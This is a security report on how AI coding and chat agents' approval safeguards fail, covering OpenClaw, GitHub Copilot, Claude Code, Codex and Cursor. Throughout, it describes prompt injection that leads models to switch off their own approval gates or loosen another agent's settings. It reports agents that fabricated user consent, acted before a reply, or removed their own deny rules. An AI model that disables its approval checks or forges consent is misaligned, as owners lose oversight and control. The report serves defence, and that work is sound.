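OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat applications such as Discord, Telegram and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and the project took its present name in January 2026. The agent can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. It can send a permission prompt to a chat and accept a typed reply, so the owner can approve a command from a phone. The approval arrives as text through the same application as people's other messages to the agent, whereas Windows shows its permission prompts on a desktop that other programs cannot reach.

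In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from January 31 to April 15, 2026. An advisory describes a flaw and lists the affected versions. Many flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in public databases. Five of the flaws that OpenClaw repaired between February and April concern overrides. Two let a chat user or a connected program give an approval that only someone else was entitled to give. The other three let the model change OpenClaw's settings, including, at first, the setting that made OpenClaw ask for approval.

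### How the gate works

In OpenClaw, a program called the gateway receives messages from the chat applications, passes them to the model, and holds any command that needs approval until an answer arrives. A separate process on the owner's machine then runs the command.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for deciding whether a command can run on the owner's machine. The strictest refuses every command, and the loosest runs every command without asking. The other three run the commands on an allowlist. One of them refuses all other commands, one asks a person about them, and one sends them to an automatic reviewer before a person. The machine that runs the commands also keeps its own approval settings in a separate file, and OpenClaw applies whichever is stricter, the mode or those settings. If a command needs approval and OpenClaw can't reach anyone, it refuses the command unless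 the owner has configured it otherwise.

An approval covers one command. The gateway stores the command and its working folder with the request, and it rejects the run if either has changed by the time the approval arrives. These checks don't establish who gave the approval.

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, commands on the owner's machine run without approval by default, which the maintainers describe as an intentional choice for a single trusted user. Many owners therefore never see a prompt, and the flaws in approval mattered only to owners who had turned prompts on, presumably the more cautious ones.

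### Who could type /approve

A prompt sent to a chat includes an identifier for the request. According to OpenClaw, the approver replies with /approve, the identifier, and a choice to allow the command once, allow it always or refuse it. (Codex has a command of the same name that does something different.) The harness acts on the reply directly, without using the model to interpret it. This is a safer design than the shop's monitor in the earlier example, which opened for anyone who gave the right word. But it works only if the harness checks the sender of every approval, and approvals could reach OpenClaw by several routes.

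CVE-2026-28473 was a missing check on one of those routes. Clients, the programs that connect to the gateway, carry tokens that list their permissions. One permission lets a client send messages, and another lets it answer approval requests. Calling the approval function directly required the approval permission. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026), a client with only the message permission could get the same result by sending /approve as a chat message. The gateway passed that message to the approval function over an internal connection with high privileges, so the function checked the gateway's permissions instead of the client's.

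The gateway was a confused deputy, meaning that it used its own authority to carry out a request the client wasn't authorized to make. The client could also send the agent ordinary requests, so it could presumably have asked the agent to run a command and then approved the command itself. Version 2026.2.2 fixed the flaw.

Severity scores run from 0 to 10, and the scores for this flaw depend on how much access the rater assumed the attacker already had. VulnCheck, the security company that submitted the CVE record in March, first assumed none and scored the flaw 9.8. A day later it assumed a low level of access and no longer counted any exposure of confidential data, which lowered the score to 8.1, according to the change history in NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database. GitLab assumed a high level of access and scored the flaw 7.2. The two lower scores seem more accurate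 because an attacker needed a valid token.

The fix did not cover every chat command that used the same route. On March 30, GitLab listed a similar flaw in a command that edits the list of people who may talk to the agent. Changing that list directly required administrator permission, but a client with the message permission could change it through chat.

CVE-2026-41303 was a flaw in how OpenClaw handled approvals typed in Discord. An owner could name the users allowed to approve commands, but OpenClaw ignored that list when somebody typed an approval. A Discord user who could send the agent commands but was not on the list could therefore approve a command that was waiting to run, according to OSV's *OpenClaw*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 (high) and dates the advisory to March 31. From version 2026.3.28, OpenClaw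 checks the list for typed approvals too.

The approver list protects an owner only in chat applications where OpenClaw uses one. On Discord and Telegram, only listed approvers can answer. On Microsoft Teams, anyone allowed to send the agent commands in a conversation can also approve a command that started there. This behavior is documented for Teams, but it was a flaw on Discord because the owner had been offered a list and had reason to rely on it. A team that adds the agent to a busy channel might still assume that approving a command takes more authority than requesting one.

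Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of OpenClaw's flaws to a common cause. Each part of the program does its own trust checks wherever they are needed, and there is no single point that every request must pass through. A developer who adds a new route therefore has to remember to add the check. The problem persisted after the spring. In September, OpenClaw reported on an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high in severity. One recurring cause, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), was that permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps. OpenClaw has since fixed the flaws that needed action.

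Another way to protect an approval is to move it out of the chat. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, forwards the conversation over Telegram but shows blocked network requests in a separate terminal program, where the operator allows or refuses them. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests* (2026) presents Telegram and the terminal as complementary channels. No Telegram message can approve or refuse a network request, whoever sends it. But the operator has to be at the terminal, which removes some of the convenience that draws people to a chat agent.

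### A settings tool in the model's hands

The flaws in /approve required a client or a chat user to do something, but the model could trigger CVE-2026-41349 on its own. OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing OpenClaw's own settings, so an owner can ask for a change in ordinary words instead of editing a file. Until March 2026, the model could use this tool to silently turn off the approval gate, and commands that would have waited for a person's approval then ran at once.

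The tool is available only when the agent is working for its owner. This limits who can give the agent a task while the tool is available, but it doesn't protect against instructions in other text the model reads. If the owner asks for a summary of the day's email, one of those emails may contain an injected instruction to change a setting, and the model could use the tool to follow it.

The maintainers accepted the report, changed the code on March 27 and released the fix in version 2026.3.28, which also fixed the Discord approvals. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) reproduces their assessment, which notes that they did not dismiss the report on the basis of their trust model. That model could have given them grounds to, since it treats the owner as fully trusted and the tool belongs to the owner. The advisory scores the flaw 8.2, treating it as an attack from the same machine. WatchStack's *LLM Agent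 Consent Bypass* (2026) scores it 8.7, treating it as an attack over the network. The network rating is more realistic for an agent that reads email and web pages, because whoever wrote the injected text can be anywhere.

### Why the list of protected settings kept failing

OpenClaw kept the tool and guarded it with a denylist of protected settings, which developers soon had to extend. Version 2026.4.14 stopped the tool from turning on several high-risk options, including one that disabled a login check for devices, according to Claw Times, a site that covers the project. According to OSV's entry for CVE-2026-45001, the guard still missed several groups of settings that only the operator should control, including those for the sandbox, plug-ins, login and encryption, and limits on file access. A prompt injection could cause the model to make lasting changes to these settings. Version 2026.4.20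 added them to the denylist.

OSV's advisory *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published on May 5, reports that the model could still change settings that affected how commands ran, where network traffic went, how OpenClaw passed on login credentials, and the operator's policy controls. The changes could survive a restart. Version 2026.4.23 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-45006.

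According to the advisory, people maintained the denylist by hand and didn't keep up with new settings. A developer who adds a feature usually adds settings for it, and under a denylist the model can change each new setting until someone remembers to protect it. If nobody does, the feature still works and its tests pass, so the owner sees nothing wrong. Someone finds the gap only by looking for it, and because OpenClaw was growing so fast, more gaps were always likely.

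Besides new settings, the repair in 2026.4.20 had to cover settings for individual agents that take precedence over the general ones, and edits to a single entry in a longer list. A denylist has to cover every setting that needs protection and every way of changing it.

In version 2026.4.23, the developers replaced the denylist with an allowlist of a few kinds of settings. The tool now rejects any other change before the request reaches the part of the gateway that would carry it out. If a developer forgets to add a harmless setting to the allowlist, the model can't change it, but the owner will usually notice and report it so that it can be added. Mistakes in the denylist stayed hidden until a researcher or an attacker found them.

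Replacing a denylist with an allowlist doesn't always work this well, because the harness has to recognize what is on the list. OpenClaw already used an allowlist for commands, and Suwansathit and colleagues count 77 advisories against the part of the program that enforces it. That part tried to identify a command by reading its text, and researchers kept finding ways to write a command so that it looked like something else. Settings are easier to control because OpenClaw's developers define all of them and decide how a program may refer to each one, while a shell accepts practically unlimited ways to write the same command.

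The severity ratings for the last two flaws are hard to reconcile. OpenClaw's advisory for CVE-2026-45001 rated it medium, at 6.0, because the flaw did not let an outsider take over the gateway without logging in. CraftedSignal's *OpenClaw Gateway Config Mutation Guard Bypass (CVE-2026-45001)* (2026) lists the same flaw as high, at 7.1. The advisory for CVE-2026-45006 rated it high, at 8.8, although it involved the same tool and actor. Part of the gap comes from different versions of the scoring system, and the later flaw exposed more settings. The reasoning also changed. The later advisory keeps the high rating even though only the owner's agent can use the tool, because the guard is the boundary between the model and the operator.

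### What the agent can still change

The allowlist still lets the model change some settings for its prompts and for the choice and behavior of the model. It can also change when it responds in a group chat, for example only when somebody mentions it by name. The advisory calls the set of permitted changes narrow, and none of them directly turns off a safeguard.

Some of the settings the agent can still change could help an attacker. If the permitted prompt settings include free text, an injected instruction saved there would reach the model again in later sessions, even without the original email. Switching to a weaker model might make the next injection easier. An agent that answers every message in a group also reads more text from strangers than one that answers only when named. These are risks in principle, and their severity depends on which settings are on the list.

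The allowlist also covers only the one tool. Suwansathit and colleagues note that commands outside OpenClaw's sandbox run with full access to the files on the owner's machine, and those files include the settings. An agent in the default mode, with no sandbox and no prompts, could probably change a protected setting with an ordinary command. The allowlist is therefore most useful to an owner who has also restricted which commands the agent can run. OpenClaw advises treating anyone who can modify the settings files as a trusted operator. That rule is sensible for people but awkward to apply to an agent with the same access.

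By September 2026, OpenClaw had given the agent another way to request changes. A separate tool translates each request into one of a fixed set of operations and checks whether the agent's current permissions allow it. According to OpenClaw, an agent in a restricted mode needs a person's approval for such a change. An agent with full access, which is the default, does not, although limits on particular tools, files and operations still apply. A fixed set of operations is easier to check than free editing of a settings file, but in the default mode an agent compromised by prompt injection can still make any permitted change.

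### A model the maintainers don't trust

In the May advisory, the maintainers describe the model as "not a trusted principal", meaning that OpenClaw should not treat the model's requests as having the operator's authority. In their published trust model, they tell owners to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage this could do.

The maintainers don't count a report that someone has tricked the model as a vulnerability by itself, because they expect that to happen. It counts if the trick gets the model past a policy, a login check or a sandbox, as the settings flaws did. OpenClaw describes approval prompts as guardrails that reduce accidents and express what the operator intends, but it recommends sandboxes and separate machines where an owner needs a strong barrier.

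This division of work is defensible, and it fits the evidence that models can't reliably tell a user's words from a tool's output. But it leaves a lot to owners. Someone who turns on approval prompts probably expects them to stop a manipulated agent and may not read the page that explains their limits. The default settings also fit poorly with the project's advice, because the project assumes the model can be manipulated but lets it run commands on the owner's machine without asking.

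It is uncertain whether anyone has used these flaws against a real owner. The five advisories describe what an attacker or a model could do, and none reports an actual attack. In May, CraftedSignal marked CVE-2026-45001 as absent from the US government's catalog of flaws with confirmed exploitation. WatchStack had found no public demonstration of CVE-2026-41349 and listed its estimated probability of exploitation as 0.47 percent. Both are weak evidence that the flaws went unused, because many people run OpenClaw on a personal computer with no security staff watching it, and if a model silently turned off its own approval prompts, the owner might notice nothing to report. Attackers have shown interest in the software by other routes. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious add-on, distributed through OpenClaw's plug-in channel, that got the model to install harmful software without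 passing through the command checks.

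## GitHub Copilot: a project file that could turn approval off

OpenClaw's model changed settings through a tool made for that purpose. GitHub Copilot's model could turn off approval by editing a project file, because the setting was stored there and the agent could edit project files without asking.

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant whose agent mode edits files and runs commands inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that Copilot saved its edits to the open project folder without waiting for approval. He then looked for a file in that folder that could give the agent more power. As he explains in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, VS Code read some of its settings from a project file, and one of them turned off every confirmation. Microsoft considered the setting experimental, but the standard version of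 VS Code included it.

Anyone who could plant text in something Copilot read, such as source code or a web page, could therefore try to make it change that setting. If the attempt succeeded, the agent could immediately run commands on the developer's computer without asking for approval.

Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had reported the same flaw, and Ari Marzuk also seems to have found it independently.

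Microsoft published the flaw on August 12 as CVE-2025-53773, with a severity of 7.8. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a separate Microsoft program. A company that relied on the record to decide what to update could have overlooked VS Code. On August 13, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that listed no known exploitation.

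### Approval after the fact

A GitHub researcher, whom The Stack names as Michael Stepankin, found a related flaw during a security review. In GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, he describes a test in which planted text led Copilot to edit the user's personal settings file, outside the project. The edit changed which program VS Code ran to give the agent an extra tool.

VS Code displayed the edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but it had already saved the file. The "keep" button therefore did nothing, and the program started before Stepankin could review the change. GitHub had chosen to save edits immediately because the agent works step by step across several files.

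Reviewing a change afterwards is often good enough for source code, which usually does nothing until somebody runs it, but not for settings that take effect as soon as the file changes. VS Code reloaded its settings after each edit, so saving the settings file had the same effect as giving the editor a command. The project folder held both the code the agent was working on and the settings that governed the agent, which made it an in-band control channel.

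This is easy to miss because a settings file looks like a document. People read it and store it beside their code, and the agent edits it with the same tool it uses to correct a spelling mistake. Other project files can have similar effects. Rehberger pointed to files that define tasks for the editor to run or list extra tools for the agent. The Hacker News (2025) reported related flaws in the code editors Cursor and Zed and the coding agent Roo Code, where an injected instruction could change a setting that named a program for the editor to run. Anthropic addressed the problem in Claude Code with a security warning.

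### Why a lasting change is worse

A user who wrongly approves one command is still asked to approve the next. If the agent turns off the approval prompts, every later command runs without one, and the user loses the chance to notice that something is wrong. Closing the session removes the injected text from the model's input, but the setting stays in the file, so the prompts stay off until someone notices the change and reverses it.

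An agent can also make such a change without an attacker. Roli Bosch, who runs a small AI research business, described a case in *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, a 2026 post on the blog lpci. Bosch had told Claude Code to block itself from publishing code, and it had added deny rules to its own settings file. When the rules later blocked two contributions Bosch wanted to send, Bosch asked Claude Code either to explain how to change the settings or to give itself full permission. The agent deleted the two rules, published both contributions and offered to put the rules back.

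Bosch's request could reasonably be read as permission, so the case is weak evidence that the model disobeyed. It does show that the deny rules depended on how the model interpreted the request, because Claude Code enforced the rules only while they were in the file, and the model could remove them.

### What Microsoft and GitHub changed

Microsoft followed the August fix with a broader one in VS Code 1.104, released on September 11, 2025. According to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), Copilot now had to ask before editing files outside the workspace, files in common system folders, and dotfiles. Dotfiles have names that begin with a dot, and many programs keep their settings in them. Users could also require approval for other kinds of files.

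Microsoft also renamed the setting that turned off all confirmations and deliberately didn't carry over old choices, so everyone who had turned confirmations off got them back. VS Code began showing a warning the first time the setting was about to take effect. Microsoft had found that people were using the setting without thinking enough about the consequences, and that some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. The reset would also have cancelled a change that an injected instruction had made under the old name.

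The new confirmations also had flaws. In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed that an attacker could get around the protection for sensitive files by exploiting how Copilot's chat extension handled file paths. It also disclosed a second way around that protection, caused by inadequate checking of the model's output. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the severity of the first flaw as 6.8 (*CVE-2025-62449*, 2025) and the second as 5.0 (*CVE-2025-62453*, 2025). A more serious flaw, which INCIBE rates at 8.0 (*CVE-2025-64660*, 2025), followed nine days later. It involved a different kind of project file whose contents could override the usual settings, according to The Hacker News, and it worked only if the user had let the agent edit files without approval.

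Even when the confirmations work as intended, they apply only to supported editing tools and don't stop every change made by a terminal command or another tool, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. A user can also skip the confirmations by allowing all actions or by saving an approval for a particular file. VS Code still saves ordinary edits before the user reviews them. Cursor similarly lets agents edit most workspace files without approval but requires it for configuration files.

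A stronger repair is to stop taking permissions from files the agent can write. VS Code does this in part. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, it copies a user's personal rules for approving commands and web addresses to the program that runs local Copilot sessions, but not the rules in a project's settings. Similarly, Anthropic states that if a project's settings file selects the mode that skips prompts, Claude Code starts the session in the mode that asks the user instead. The restriction is weaker for auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. If a project file selects auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting but then uses its built-in default instead of the user's personal default. In recent versions the built-in default is auto mode for most interactive sessions, so an agent that wrote this setting could still cancel a user's choice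 to approve actions personally.

### Trusting a project before the agent reads it

GitHub's security post recommends two further precautions. One is Workspace Trust, a VS Code feature that opens an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode, where the editor doesn't run the project's tasks automatically and limits which of the project's settings apply. Restricted mode also disables agents, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. VS Code's June 2026 releases made the feature easier to use by letting people browse a new folder before deciding whether to trust it, according to GitHub (2026).

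Workspace Trust protects a developer who is inspecting a stranger's code. But the developer has to trust the project before using an agent on it, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that extra tool programs listed in a trusted project can start without another prompt. Trusting a project also doesn't make the other material an agent reads any safer. In Stepankin's tests, the planted text was in a GitHub issue, a public discussion page where people report bugs. He found that such text could mislead all the leading models of mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, which seemed the most resistant.

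GitHub also recommends running the agent in a container or on a separate machine in the cloud, so that its commands can't reach the developer's own computer. This limits the immediate damage if the approval gate fails, but it may not stop a changed setting from persisting. A container usually shares the project folder with the developer's computer, so the altered file is still there if the developer later opens the folder outside the container.

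### When one agent edits another's settings

Many developers use more than one coding agent on the same project, and each agent keeps settings there. Rehberger warned in August 2025 that one agent might overwrite another's settings. In September he demonstrated this and named the problem cross-agent privilege escalation. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) observed that well-designed agents could no longer change their own settings, but that running several agents together brought back the same vulnerability.

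The weakness was still there six months later. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (2026) reported that Claude Code and Codex generally refused to weaken their own settings but could be led to weaken each other's. Kaplan didn't report how often this worked.

Each agent acts as a confused deputy. The user lets it write project files, and it uses that permission to change a file that controls another agent. A sandbox may not prevent this, because it typically makes the agent's own settings read-only and leaves the rest of the project writable. The second agent loads the altered settings the next time it starts, perhaps days later and with fewer restrictions than the first agent had.

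The protection therefore has to cover the settings of every agent on the machine. Each developer could protect the other products' settings too, but would have to update the denylist whenever a new agent appears or an existing one moves its files. OpenClaw's developers couldn't keep such a list complete even for their own settings. VS Code's rule about dotfiles is more general and probably covers many other agents' settings without naming them, though terminal commands can still get around it.

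### Protected paths

Claude Code and Codex both use the operating system to make certain files and folders, known as protected paths, read-only inside an otherwise writable project. These limits apply regardless of the model's output.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands that Claude Code runs. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package, sandboxes all of Claude Code, including its file-editing tools. Anthropic says the runtime by default blocks changes to several kinds of files in the main project folder, including scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, the project's list of extra tool programs, its custom commands and agents, and the files that a command shell loads when it starts.

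The runtime doesn't automatically protect every file that Claude Code loads settings from. Claude Code has to write to some of its own configuration folders to work, so the user has to give it access to them and then block the sensitive files inside. Otherwise, a sandboxed session can leave behind permission rules or commands that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected files only once, at launch. It can miss copies in subfolders, and it doesn't cover anything created later in the session. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens, so it also covers new files. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

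MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's built-in sandbox. The sandbox protected one of the project's settings files but left another unprotected if it was missing at startup. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add commands that would run with the user's full access when Claude Code restarted. Anthropic fixed the flaw, rated 7.7, in version 2.1.2.

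Codex protects a project's Git folder and two folders for agent settings. OpenAI says the two settings folders are read-only when they exist as directories, but it is unclear whether an agent could create a missing one. The protected folders don't include those for Claude Code's or VS Code's settings. In full-access mode, Codex has no sandbox and therefore no protected paths.

### Settings held by an administrator

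An organization can also keep the important settings where neither the agent nor the developer can change them. Anthropic lets administrators set rules for Claude Code in an online console or in a settings file installed on each computer. User and project settings can't override these rules. An administrator can turn off the mode that skips prompts and, according to Anthropic, make Claude Code ignore all permission rules from users and projects. Claude Code then ignores a permissive rule that a second agent adds to a project file, but it also ignores stricter rules that a careful developer has added. In Codex, administrators can restrict which approval policies and sandbox modes are available.

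Kaplan points out that these controls do nothing until somebody sets them up, and that an organization has to do this separately for every agent. According to Microsoft's guidance for VS Code, Claude and Codex can't enforce the controls an organization sets for Copilot, so VS Code disables both when those controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception. An exception lets them run but doesn't make them follow Copilot's rules. Disabling them is inconvenient for developers who use several agents, but it prevents them from running in the editor outside the organization's controls. It presumably doesn't affect an agent that the developer starts in a separate terminal.

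An agent's own settings can't enforce every restriction. Anthropic notes that an administrator can require Claude Code's built-in sandbox, but Claude Code can't make developers run it in a container. The organization has to use other software to block Claude Code from running anywhere else.

People working alone are the least likely to benefit, because they are usually the administrators of their own computers, and an agent running with administrator rights could change a protected settings file stored there. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to skip prompts when it runs as root, the administrator account, but that check applies only to Claude Code.

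## Agents that took other text for the user's consent

Coding agents often ask for permission in ordinary conversation, for example by asking whether to publish finished work and waiting for a reply. If the user has turned off the harness's permission prompts or has already allowed the command, only the model keeps the agent from acting before the user agrees, and it has to judge from its input text whether the user has agreed. In 2026, users of several products reported agents that went ahead after a reply no person had written.

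### Replies nobody sent

In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code in late January to preview a draft article and name the five worst errors. Dwyer had been running it without permission prompts since the previous June. Claude Code listed five typos, then wrote a message as if it were Dwyer, saying that the typos were intentional and that Claude Code should deploy the article. It then published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied that Dwyer had written the message. It corrected the typos and published again, so the harm was small.

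In a second case, Claude Code was looking for cheap flights and hadn't found prices for every route. It asked the user, Dwyer, whether to search again, then wrote a reply as if it were Dwyer, saying that the results were enough and that Dwyer would check the missing routes by hand. The only harm was an unfinished search.

In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) added two cases from other users in April. In one, Claude told itself to tear down an H100, an expensive Nvidia processor for AI work, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In the other, it asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's version history) and treated its own question as the user's approval. Dwyer doesn't report what either user lost.

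Two people saw something similar when they used Claude Code to monitor the training of AI models. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that between checks, Claude Code sometimes wrote itself a message marked as coming from a human. Some of these messages told it to monitor the training differently, and it did. A commenter described a case from late March in which Claude Code asked whether to commit some code and update the project's instruction file, then answered yes itself and specified a new default for the file. The commenter interrupted it before it changed anything.

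The Cursor case dates from May 27, 2026, and involved Claude Opus 4.7. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that offered its user several options. A message choosing one of them appeared, although the user had sent nothing, and the agent treated it as the user's choice. Other false messages contained instructions to continue an interrupted reply, and the repeated requests used up part of the user's monthly quota. The user reported no damaged files. Cursor paid about $30 in compensation, but the user had lost confidence in the agent and stopped using the product.

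### Going ahead without an answer

An agent can also act before the user answers, without inventing a reply. *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, describes this behavior in Gemini 3.1 Pro running in Antigravity, Google's coding editor. The agent asked whether to proceed and edited a source file in the same turn, while the user was still reading the proposal. It had written in its visible reasoning that it was awaiting confirmation.

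The harness evidently treated the question as ordinary text and the edit as an ordinary tool call, so nothing made the edit wait for the user's answer. The user asked Google to stop the model's turn whenever the model asks for confirmation. The thread contains no reply from Google and no report of lasting damage.

Cursor's harness sometimes answered the agent's questions in place of the user. A user who tested its question tool found that it could return a message that the user had skipped a question, at least once while the user was typing the answers. *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* reports that, for questions of the same form, the delay was 18 minutes in one run and more than two hours in another. The user's answers apparently arrived too late, and the agent carried on without them.

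Anthropic briefly built similar behavior into Claude Code on purpose. From July 1, 2026, Claude Code continued on its own if the user left one of its questions unanswered for 60 seconds, and Anthropic hadn't documented the change, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*. A practical reason to want this is that an agent otherwise stops working until its user comes back, as Tsukuboshi (2026) points out in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting*.

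Two days later, Anthropic turned the timer off by default and kept it as an option. The headline overstates the fault, because the timer applied to multiple-choice questions that the model asks during its work, not to the harness's permission prompts. But a model may use such a question to ask about anything, and continuing after a minute, though reasonable when the question is about the color of a chart, is dangerous when it is about deleting a database.

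### A labeling error or a model's invention

Dwyer blamed the false replies on the harness, saying that Claude Code labels text from the model's internal reasoning as the user's. That would explain why the model so confidently attributed the text to Dwyer. When commenters objected to giving an agent so much access, Dwyer answered that regular users learn what mistakes a model tends to make and adjust its access to suit, and that confusion about who said what is a different kind of fault. This is a fair point about trust, but the agent's access still determines how much damage it can do. With permission prompts on, the deployment would probably have triggered one, and text in the conversation couldn't have counted as approval.

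There is good evidence that harnesses mislabel text. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code treat scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other services) as if someone had typed them. In auto mode, such a message could approve a waiting action. Cursor's staff confirmed that their program sometimes told the model to continue an interrupted reply when the reply was already complete.

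But a labeling error in one program can't explain every case. After Dwyer's April post, readers reported the same confusion in other interfaces and with other companies' models, including on ChatGPT's website. Dwyer added these reports to the post and wrote that the fault seemed to occur when a conversation was close to the maximum length the model could handle.

The other explanation is that the model writes the user's part itself. Language models first learn to continue all kinds of text, including both sides of a conversation. Later training teaches them to write only the assistant's side, and the harness normally stops a model that produces the marker for a new user turn. But nothing stops the model from writing a sentence that sounds like the user without the marker, and it then reads that sentence back as part of the conversation. Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker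 largely by how the text sounds, so a model could plausibly mistake its own imitation for a message from the user.

The LessWrong commenter's case fits this explanation. In the excerpt, the false reply has the same symbol as the model's own messages, while the commenter's real message has a different one. When challenged, the model also conceded that the user hadn't written the reply, whereas Dwyer's agent insisted that the user had. A model's account of who wrote something is therefore poor evidence either way. A log of exactly what the harness sent to the model would be better evidence, but none of these reports includes one.

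The two faults can also combine. Cursor's staff found that the model's replies sometimes copied the tags Cursor puts around a user's message. Cursor did not neutralize these tags, so the copied text could look like a real user message. This and the false instruction to continue together caused the loop that used up the quota.

Another commenter on LessWrong raised the more troubling possibility that training leads models to imagine users' permission. Training rewards models both for following instructions and for completing tasks, and these can conflict, for example when a user wants every test to pass and one test is very hard. A model that imagines the user letting it skip the test no longer faces a conflict. The commenter offered no evidence that training has had this effect, and the flight search is hard to explain this way, but the possibility is a reason to check what the invented replies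 tend to permit.

None of the reports gives a rate for the fault. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not for months. Dwyer suspected that people notice it mainly when the agent permits itself to do something bad. If so, harmless instances would be missing from the reports.

### How Anthropic and Cursor responded

Anthropic acknowledged this problem most clearly in a release note from July 8, 2026. Claude Code notifies the model when a background task finishes, and Anthropic changed these notifications to state that no human input has occurred. It said the change was meant to stop the model from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The late-March case shows why the notifications matter. The model had asked a question, the next message to arrive was a notice that a background agent had finished, and the false reply came directly after that notice.

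The new wording only informs the model, so it works only if the model heeds it. The same release added a rule for auto mode that blocks tampering with the files in which Claude Code saves its conversations. Without this rule, an agent that could edit those files could forge the user's consent in the history. A week later, Anthropic reported that Claude now waited for background agents to finish instead of inventing their results. That fault is related, but the user's label is unlikely to have caused it.

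Anthropic also restricted what other programs could do in the user's name. On June 6, it stopped treating messages from a user's other Claude sessions as having the user's authority. MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* (2026) reported in August that the newer version of this feature shows incoming messages as labeled cards with a link to the sender. Anthropic says the receiving session can also hold a message until the user approves it. In November, Anthropic stopped custom scripts in its cloud-based Cowork sessions from replacing a user's answer to a question before the model read it.

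In a later reply, Cursor told the user that false requests to continue should be much less common in current versions. The false user messages were still an open problem, and the company gave no date for a fix.

### OpenClaw's messages between sessions

A labeling fault in OpenClaw could make other text look like the user's, even if the model made no mistake. One OpenClaw session can send a message to another, for instance to hand over part of a task. According to GitHub's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026), an advisory published on February 18, OpenClaw stored these messages under the user's label and kept no record of where they came from. Neither the receiving model nor any program that later read the conversation could distinguish them from the owner's messages.

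A session that had read a malicious web page could therefore pass an instruction to a second session, where it would appear to come from the owner. If the second session had more access, it could be tricked into using that access for the attacker (a "confused deputy"). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22455* (2026) lists the severity as 7.1 (high), and the advisory describes no actual attack.

OpenClaw version 2026.2.13 began recording each message's origin. Programs that read saved conversations now check this record, and OpenClaw adds a visible note for the model when it rebuilds the conversation. The message still carries the user's label, because OpenClaw must stay compatible with the companies that supply its models. For owners who couldn't update at once, the advisory recommended restricting messages between sessions and never relying on the label alone to decide who had authority.

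The record of origin had a flaw of its own. OpenClaw allowed only one type of client program to fill in certain origin fields, but it relied on each client to declare its own type when connecting. An attacker who could log in as an operator's client could therefore falsely declare the permitted type and fill in those fields. GitLab's *GHSA-6xg4-82hv-cp6f* (2026) describes the flaw, and NixOS, a Linux project that tracks flaws in the software it distributes, lists it as affecting versions before 2026.3.28.

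### False authority in an agent's memory

Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes that the harness loads into later sessions. An attacker who can add a note can present it as coming from an administrator. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether models act on such notes. The test agent managed files and had a simulated tool for deleting them. Its memory contained an instruction to preserve the files and a planted note, presented as authoritative, with an instruction to delete them. Leong counted the trials in which the model called the deletion tool.

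Before running the main test, Leong fixed the models, the sample size and the method of analysis. GPT-5.1 wrote 50 planted notes, and Leong gave each note to each of 15 models ten times, for a total of 7,500 trials. The developer's instructions limited the agent to reading files and explicitly prohibited deletion. The models called the deletion tool in 132 trials, or 1.76 percent.

GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of the 132 deletion calls, a rate of 24 percent over its 500 trials. GPT-4o-mini made ten, GPT-4o made two, and the other twelve models made none. All 500 of the original GPT-5.5 trials had failed with a technical error, but the records counted them as cases in which the model didn't delete anything. Without them, the overall rate is 132 out of 7,000, or 1.89 percent. Leong reran the GPT-5.5 trials in October, after the planned test, which brought the total back to 7,500. The model made no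 deletion calls in the rerun.

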